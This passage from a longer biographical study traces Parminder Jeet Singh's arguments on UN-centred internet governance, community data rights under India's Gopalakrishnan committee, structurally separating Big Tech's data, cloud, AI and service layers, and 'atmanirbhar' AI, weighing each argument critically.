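The technical community worried about losing a way of working that had served it well. Graham (2011) spoke at the 2010 consultation for the Internet Society, a non-profit close to the engineers who develop internet standards. In *Oral Remarks to Un Desa Consultations on Enhanced Cooperation*, Graham said that cooperation among all stakeholders was essential and had already made progress since the WSIS.

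Some of Singh's critics in civil society shared his view that the existing system was unfair. In its *Submission to the CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2016), the Association for Progressive Communications, a global network of activists, accepted that developing countries had less influence. But it wanted to democratise internet governance at every level, not only among states. Kovacs, writing for India's Internet Democracy Project, argued in *Our submission to the CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* that governance should be distributed rather than centralised.

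Singh gave his main reply in Geneva on 18 May 2012. In *CSTD meeting on enhanced cooperation on pubic policy issues*, he asked whether people who wanted equal footing for all stakeholders really meant that someone from Google or Microsoft should vote on public policy alongside a government. He said companies represent private interests, mostly those of people who already have more power. Civil society, his own side, speaks for the public interest, he said, but it too should not claim an equal role with governments in the final decision. This partly answered the question he had left open at Hyderabad, where he had wanted civil society to have a say in decisions.

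The reply is strong against anyone who wants companies to have a vote, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, who answer to its owners. It also shows that countries were inconsistent if they made policy through the OECD committee and then objected to the same method at the UN.

This argument is weaker against Kovacs and the Association for Progressive Communications, who could oppose a central UN body without wanting Google to vote in it. It also depends on governments representing their people. Singh admitted that many do so badly, but answered that democracy's imperfections were no reason to give up on it. But some governments hold no free elections at all, and an equal footing for states would give them the same standing as democracies. He believed that making global governance more democratic would also help democracy within countries, but he didn't explain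 how, and people living under censorship had good reason to want a stronger answer.

Distributed governance puts small countries at a disadvantage. Large companies and rich governments can send people to dozens of forums, while a small country's ministry may struggle to follow two. On this point, Singh's argument for a single forum where everyone has a seat is hard to rebut.

He was less convincing when he claimed that India's committee would give outsiders a bigger role than any other body making substantive global policy. At the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, employers' and workers' delegates vote on international conventions alongside governments. That example also undermines his wider principle, since employers there have voted on public policy for about a century and most people don't consider this incompatible with democracy. Singh could reply that workers have votes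 too, and that no comparable organisation represents the users of Google.

### Best Bits and the Just Net Coalition

Singh worked for a time with people on the other side of this argument. Best Bits, a global civil society network on internet governance, began in 2012. Its programme (Best Bits, 2013) lists Singh and Joy Liddicoat as leaders of the session on enhanced cooperation and the IGF, and Kovacs and Jeremy Malcolm as leaders of a discussion of the network's future. In its answer to the first working group, Best Bits pointed out that the Tunis agreement did not necessarily require a single central mechanism, whereas Singh thought an effective mechanism had to be a dedicated UN body.

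IT for Change says it became a founding member of the Just Net Coalition in February 2014. The coalition gave Singh allies who shared his position, which it set out two months later for NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. A gathering of over 90 civil society groups beforehand favoured a decentralised multistakeholder model, but the Just Net Coalition argued that only appropriate government involvement could make internet governance democratic, because private companies are not democratic institutions.

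Its submission added detail to the design Singh had outlined in 2012. Under this plan, a UN body would handle wider policy. A separate board of 10 to 15 technical experts with political backing, drawn from five regions, would take over the US government's supervision of ICANN. The board would only be able to advise the engineers who set standards.

The coalition and its allies then called for an Internet Social Forum as an alternative to the follow-up to NETmundial that ICANN and the World Economic Forum were promoting. It was modelled on the World Social Forum, a gathering of movements opposed to corporate-led globalisation. At the 2015 IGF, Singh took part in a workshop on organising the new forum. In October 2015 he also attended a joint civil society meeting in New York with members of the other camp, including Kovacs and the Association for Progressive Communications.

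The US gave up its role in approving changes to the root zone file in 2016, and no UN board replaced it. ICANN remained under American law, which Singh still thought unacceptable. That November, IT for Change and seven other Indian organisations issued a statement asking ICANN to end US jurisdiction over it. They suggested, among other things, a rule that ICANN would move abroad automatically if any US authority interfered with its global decisions, with a duplicate headquarters kept ready. The Just Net Coalition and the Association for Progressive Communications supported the statement.

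## Data and AI policy, and his work after IT for Change

Singh had already begun to work on data when the second UN working group ended without agreement in January 2018. He had written a paper on digital industrialisation for the Commonwealth Secretariat in 2017, and in September 2018 he wrote about data localisation, which requires companies to keep data in the country it comes from. He still objected that a few companies and powerful states were making the rules for everyone else, but he now thought their power came mostly from the data they collected and the AI they could build with it.

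Singh and Vipra (2019) argued in *Economic Rights Over Data* that privacy law could solve only part of the problem, because much valuable data is aggregated or anonymised and individual rights don't cover it. They wanted groups, such as a nation, a village or the workers in a trade, to have collective rights over this data.

### Official committees

According to a profile by Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, Singh belonged to the Indian government committee that developed the first draft of an e-commerce policy and to a National Security Council committee on cyber-security. The profile is from his time as executive director but gives no dates for either role. The first draft was probably the version that circulated in 2018, before the government published a draft in February 2019.

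His part in the first Digital Economy Report from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, is harder to judge. Aspen Digital says he was "involved with" its development in 2019, which could mean drafting a chapter or commenting on one. Both of his main 2020 policy papers quote the report's finding that American and Chinese companies accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms.

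He later joined a Think20 task force on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. Think20 is a network of think tanks that advises the G20. The profiles don't give a year, but he very likely served in 2023, when India made the subject a priority of its G20 presidency. Gurumurthy went on to co-lead Think20's digital work under the Brazilian and South African presidencies, according to IT for Change.

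His appointment to the government's expert committee on data governance, usually called the Gopalakrishnan committee, was the most important one for his own ideas. While he was a member, he and Gurumurthy published their own plan for a data governance law.

### A law to create a data commons

By 2020 several countries, including India, Britain and France, had AI strategies that called for more data sharing so that domestic companies could compete. Most of these strategies assumed that companies would share once governments had dealt with problems such as security and legal liability. In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) argued that this was naive, because exclusive data was the big platforms' main advantage and they were unlikely to give it to future competitors. Uber and Facebook released some data for public benefit, but only when it helped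 their own interests or did them no harm.

Singh and Gurumurthy instead proposed a data commons, in which the law treats certain data as a shared resource. They set aside personal data, which identifies someone, and public data, which government agencies produce. Companies would also keep private data, which arises mostly inside the company. They called the rest community data and wanted it to belong to the community it describes. It was mainly aggregated or anonymised data about groups of people, their belongings or their natural surroundings.

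They used "belong" to mean that the community would have the first claim on the data's value and the main say over its use, though others could hold lesser rights in it. A company that collected the data would become its custodian, and a trustee would act for the community. The trustee for a town or region could be the nearest suitable level of government. An independent National Data Trust, with some of the powers of a court, would decide what data companies had to share and on what terms. It could require them to share some data for free and some at a fair and non-discriminatory price, and leave the rest to a regulated market.

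In ride-hailing, for example, a record of one passenger's journey is personal data, so the law would not cover it. The pattern of thousands of journeys, such as how many people travel from a suburb to the main station at eight in the morning, would be community data. Uber would still collect and store this data, but the city, as trustee, could set rules for its use, and the Trust could order Uber to give it to a new local competitor or to the people planning bus routes. Uber's internal business records would stay private.

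It is much less clear who would own Uber's forecast of tomorrow's demand, which it makes by processing community data. Singh and Gurumurthy acknowledged that somebody would have to work out when processed data becomes the company's own. That is a large gap, because the forecast is worth far more to a competitor than the raw counts.

The plan was more cautious than its language about ownership suggests. Like the UN treaty Singh had proposed in 2016, the law would be only a framework, and existing practices in each sector would remain lawful until the government made rules for it. Passing the law would therefore change almost nothing by itself, and companies could fight each set of rules as it came up. Companies might also get exclusive use of some data for a limited time as a reward for collecting it.

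Singh and Gurumurthy drew their theory from Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage pastures, fisheries and forests without selling them off or ruining them. They argued that data resembles these resources because people can over-exploit, deplete and pollute its value. This is the weakest part of their case, because a pasture runs out of grass if too many cattle graze it, but Uber still has its traffic data after giving a competitor a copy. Uber loses only its advantage over the competitor, which the law was meant to remove.

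Ostrom's work also raises a problem for their design. They list her principles for managing a commons, which begin with clear boundaries around the group and include letting the people affected help to change the rules. A city's traffic data describes passengers, drivers and residents, who want different things. Drivers might want the data to bargain over pay, while passengers might want it to bring fares down. If the city government is the trustee, officials will in practice decide between them. Singh and Gurumurthy also gave the nation "overall controlling rights" over data generated within it, so a national government could presumably overrule the city.

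Their political argument is better. Whoever holds detailed data about a group knows a great deal about how to influence it, and the group usually has no say in who holds the data. This argument doesn't depend on data being like a pasture. It supports giving the group some rights, but doesn't settle whether a government should exercise them.

### The Gopalakrishnan committee

India's IT ministry set up the committee in 2019 under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and it published a draft report for consultation in July 2020. IT for Change lists an article from that year in which Singh explained the draft and described its main purpose as making data widely available in society. The committee proposed rules for sharing non-personal data, including privately held data, and rights for communities over data about them. Data Governance Network's *Community Rights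 Over Non-Personal Data* (2021) describes the regulation of privately held data as unlike anything existing or under discussion in other countries.

The community rights look much like those Singh and Gurumurthy had proposed six months earlier. He was on the committee this time, so his influence is more plausible than it was with India's 2011 proposal at the UN. But the idea was already under discussion in Delhi. Singh himself noted that an earlier expert committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna had raised community data in 2018, as had the e-commerce draft of February 2019. He may also have been involved in the e-commerce work, but there is no public record of what he contributed to either committee.

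Business groups objected that compulsory sharing would take away the return on money companies had spent collecting data. But under the proposals in Singh's 2020 papers, companies would keep their private data, and the rules could provide for payment or a period of exclusive use where companies had added real value. He also argued that a competitor could not simply collect the same data itself, because it would first need a search engine or marketplace as large as Google's or Amazon's. This argument is persuasive for the largest platforms, but less so for a mid-sized company that has built a useful dataset in a competitive market.

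Privacy researchers worried that people could identify individuals from anonymised data, especially by combining datasets. Singh took privacy seriously and held that people keep their rights in data after it is anonymised. He thought the organisations managing personal data should track what happens to it after that and, where appropriate, share any profit among the people it came from. He doesn't address the fact that an organisation can only pay those people if it knows which records came from whom, and that keeping this link makes the data less anonymous.

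*Exploring community data rights over non-personal data*, a Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy column in Bar and Bench, described the claim to community rights as a call for distributive justice. It criticized earlier government texts for using phrases such as "societal commons" without working out what they meant, but said such claims often follow from established legal principles, such as the doctrine that a state holds some resources in trust for the public.

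The committee revised its draft in December 2020 and narrowed compulsory data sharing to purposes of public good. This change moved the draft away from Singh's main economic aim of helping Indian companies compete with the large platforms. India's 2023 data protection law covers only personal data, so it didn't create the community rights the committee had recommended.

Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) kept to their view in *Economic Governance of Data*, criticising existing efforts for staying within individual rights, markets and private property. They argued that private claims to data could still have a place within a system based on communities and commons.

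### Breaking up Big Tech

Unlike the data commons, which would have left companies such as Uber and Google intact, Singh's other proposal of 2020 would have broken them up. In *Breaking up Big Tech*, Singh (2020) argued that these companies are powerful because they do four things at once: they collect data, run the cloud computers that process it, turn it into what he called digital intelligence, and use that intelligence to provide services to the public. Each activity strengthens the others. More customers bring more data, which improves the service and makes it harder for anyone to leave.

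He didn't think regulators could deal with this by punishing bad behaviour. The European Commission had fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android phone software, and Google remained dominant. He argued that by the time officials understood what a company was doing with its data, its position might be impossible to reverse. He therefore wanted regulators to be able to split the four activities among different companies and keep them separate. Some countries had done this in telecoms, separating the underlying network from the companies selling connections over it.

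In the data layer, independent organisations would collect and manage data and give companies access for agreed purposes. Singh pointed to Japan's optional "information banks", which manage personal data for individuals and can let them earn money from it. He doubted that optional schemes could survive against companies with so many ways to tempt or pressure their users, so he thought separation might have to be compulsory. He also counted data localisation as a kind of separation, because it puts people's data within reach of their own courts.

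He wanted something like net neutrality, the rule that a telecoms company must carry all traffic alike, for cloud computing. He thought a company renting out computers should learn nothing from what its customers do on them. This was already difficult in 2020, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were offering AI tools along with storage, and the tools usually needed access to the customer's data. He thought European and Indian plans for shared technical rules were promising but would fail without a law to back them.

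His most original idea was to separate intelligence from services, which he explained using ride-hailing. Google could develop general AI for transport, using location data and data from vehicles on the road. It would have to offer this AI to carmakers and taxi companies on equal terms, but it could not make cars or run taxis itself. Uber could run taxis and build whatever AI it needed to manage them in a particular city. It could also pass data or its own AI to a specialist developer, but it could not become a specialist supplier of AI to other taxi companies.

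Combined with the rule for the data layer, this means a passenger's journey would leave data in several separate places. The app would send personal data straight to an independent manager, which would let Uber use it to arrange the ride. A neutral cloud company would store and process the data without looking at it. Google or another developer could train on the data it had permission to use. Under the data commons, by contrast, Uber would hold nearly all of this data itself and share some when the Trust told it to.

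He also suggested a version for hospitals. Using a technique called federated learning, each hospital would keep its patient records and give a shared trust only what a model had learned from them. The hospitals would jointly own the resulting AI and use it as they saw fit. This is probably the most practical part of the paper, because hospitals already have a reason to keep records on site and don't usually compete as fiercely as taxi companies.

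The main difficulty with separation is that some products improve because one company does everything. A developer of self-driving cars learns from its own cars, changes the software and sends it back to them. Singh's rule would split that process between two companies linked by a contract. He conceded that separation might make AI somewhat less capable overall, but said society should accept the loss for a fairer distribution of power. That position is coherent, but he did not estimate the loss, which might be serious for cars that could prevent accidents.

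He described full separation as an "ideal-type" that a regulator could apply in part, to some sectors or only to large companies. He also feared that a specialist AI company might become too powerful even if it stayed out of consumer services. He concluded that the digital economy needed its own law and regulator, because competition authorities had legal force but understood little about data, while technology regulators understood data but had little legal force.

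### His views on AI

*Breaking up Big Tech* also contains Singh's most detailed discussion of an AI company. He called OpenAI "a commendable initiative" because it talked about sharing the benefits of AI with everyone, but he didn't think a secretive organisation could decide by itself how to do that. He noted that the cost of computing had already led it to set up a for-profit arm and take a billion dollars from Microsoft, partly as cloud services, which was a good early example of the integration he was warning about.

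He was also sceptical of OpenAI's aim of building artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. He thought this aim gave too little weight to local context, and he doubted that it was technically or socially feasible. His technical doubt now looks much weaker, because general-purpose models do a lot of work that people in 2020 expected to need specialised systems. But this makes his economic worry more pressing, since a few companies supplying one general system to every sector would have more power than the specialist companies he had in mind.

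After ChatGPT appeared, Singh wrote again about dependence on foreign AI. The *Hindustan Times* published his article on 25 April 2023, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024), which credits it to Singh alone. The article's web address on the newspaper's site also includes Sharad Sharma's name, so the two probably wrote it together. IT for Change's *An ‘Atmanirbhar’ AI Will Benefit India. Here’s Why* reproduces the text. *Atmanirbhar* means self-reliant, and the article also calls for "AI Swaraj", borrowing the word for self-rule from India's independence movement.

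Its example is the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which wanted AI to help it supervise the financial system and had shortlisted seven foreign companies. The article warned that the winner would see sensitive financial data continuously, and that contracts usually protect personal data but not the patterns in anonymised data. Those patterns could give foreign investors an unfair advantage or help a hostile state. The system would also be very hard to switch off once the bank relied on it.

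The article recommended that the Reserve Bank build enough expertise to control the system itself, divide the work among several outside firms and favour Indian ones. It praised the European Central Bank for keeping a list of approved consultants and choosing among them according to how sensitive each task was. But that list included foreign companies, so the example supports keeping control inside the bank better than it supports favouring Indian firms. The article also claimed that foreign AI brings foreign biases, but gave no example of such bias in financial supervision.

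Self-reliance is harder to achieve for AI as a whole than for one bank's software. The AI Now Institute, which cites the article, calls self-reliance across AI supply chains "challenging". The article does not discuss where India would get its chips or who would train its largest models.

In the article, "control" means control by Indian institutions rather than foreign companies. The article doesn't discuss whether people might lose control of AI systems, so it doesn't show what Singh thinks about that. It also doesn't propose any global rules for AI. He had included AI among the subjects for his UN agency in 2016, and in *Breaking up Big Tech* he called for national and international action, but the detailed proposals there are for national regulators. Bot Populi, IT for Change's online magazine, also has an article by him on the Chinese company Huawei that argues for "digital non-alignment"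 between the US and China.

Similar language has since become common in India. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a move towards "digital swaraj" and a mixture of global innovation and local control. In February 2026 Abhishek Singh, a senior official who has no connection to Parminder Jeet Singh's work, defined AI sovereignty as control over how systems are designed, deployed and governed, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Additional Secretary Abhishek Singh says sovereign AI does not mean working* (2026). He said it did not mean working in isolation. This is close to the 2023 article's advice to the Reserve Bank, but neither source credits the article, and many others were making the same argument.

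### Leaving IT for Change

Singh had stepped down as executive director by 2024, but the exact date is not public. Aspen Digital's profile lists him as both executive director and a member of the Think20 task force, which suggests that he held the job until at least late 2022 and probably into 2023. In a 2024 profile, the World Economic Forum calls him a "Digital Society Researcher" who was executive director "till recently". Neither the Forum nor IT for Change gives a reason for his departure.

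IT for Change's undated staff page, *ITfC Team*, does not list Singh among the directors. It describes one employee, who has worked in development since 2001, as having more than 21 years' experience, which dates the page to about 2022 or 2023 if that entry was up to date. Singh may therefore have left in 2023, but this is weak evidence because staff biographies often go years without an update. By December 2026, the organisation's leadership page listed Gurumurthy as executive director and did not mention Singh.

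He kept working on the same subjects. LobbyControl's *Beyond Big Tech*, a civil society paper from September 2024 drafted by the independent strategist Joe Westby, thanks him for his contribution as a "digital society researcher" and lists him separately from IT for Change's staff. It calls for governments to break up dominant technology companies, make their services work with competitors' and invest in public digital infrastructure. The first is close to what Singh proposed in 2020, though many other campaigners wanted it too. *Beyond Big Tech* also warns against simply transferring power from companies to the state, a danger that his own plan for government trustees did little to prevent.

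That acknowledgement is the latest dated evidence of his work. The World Economic Forum says he currently works on the governance of platforms, data and AI and belongs to many civil society networks, but it names no new employer. He appears to have been working independently in 2024, and his position since then is undocumented.
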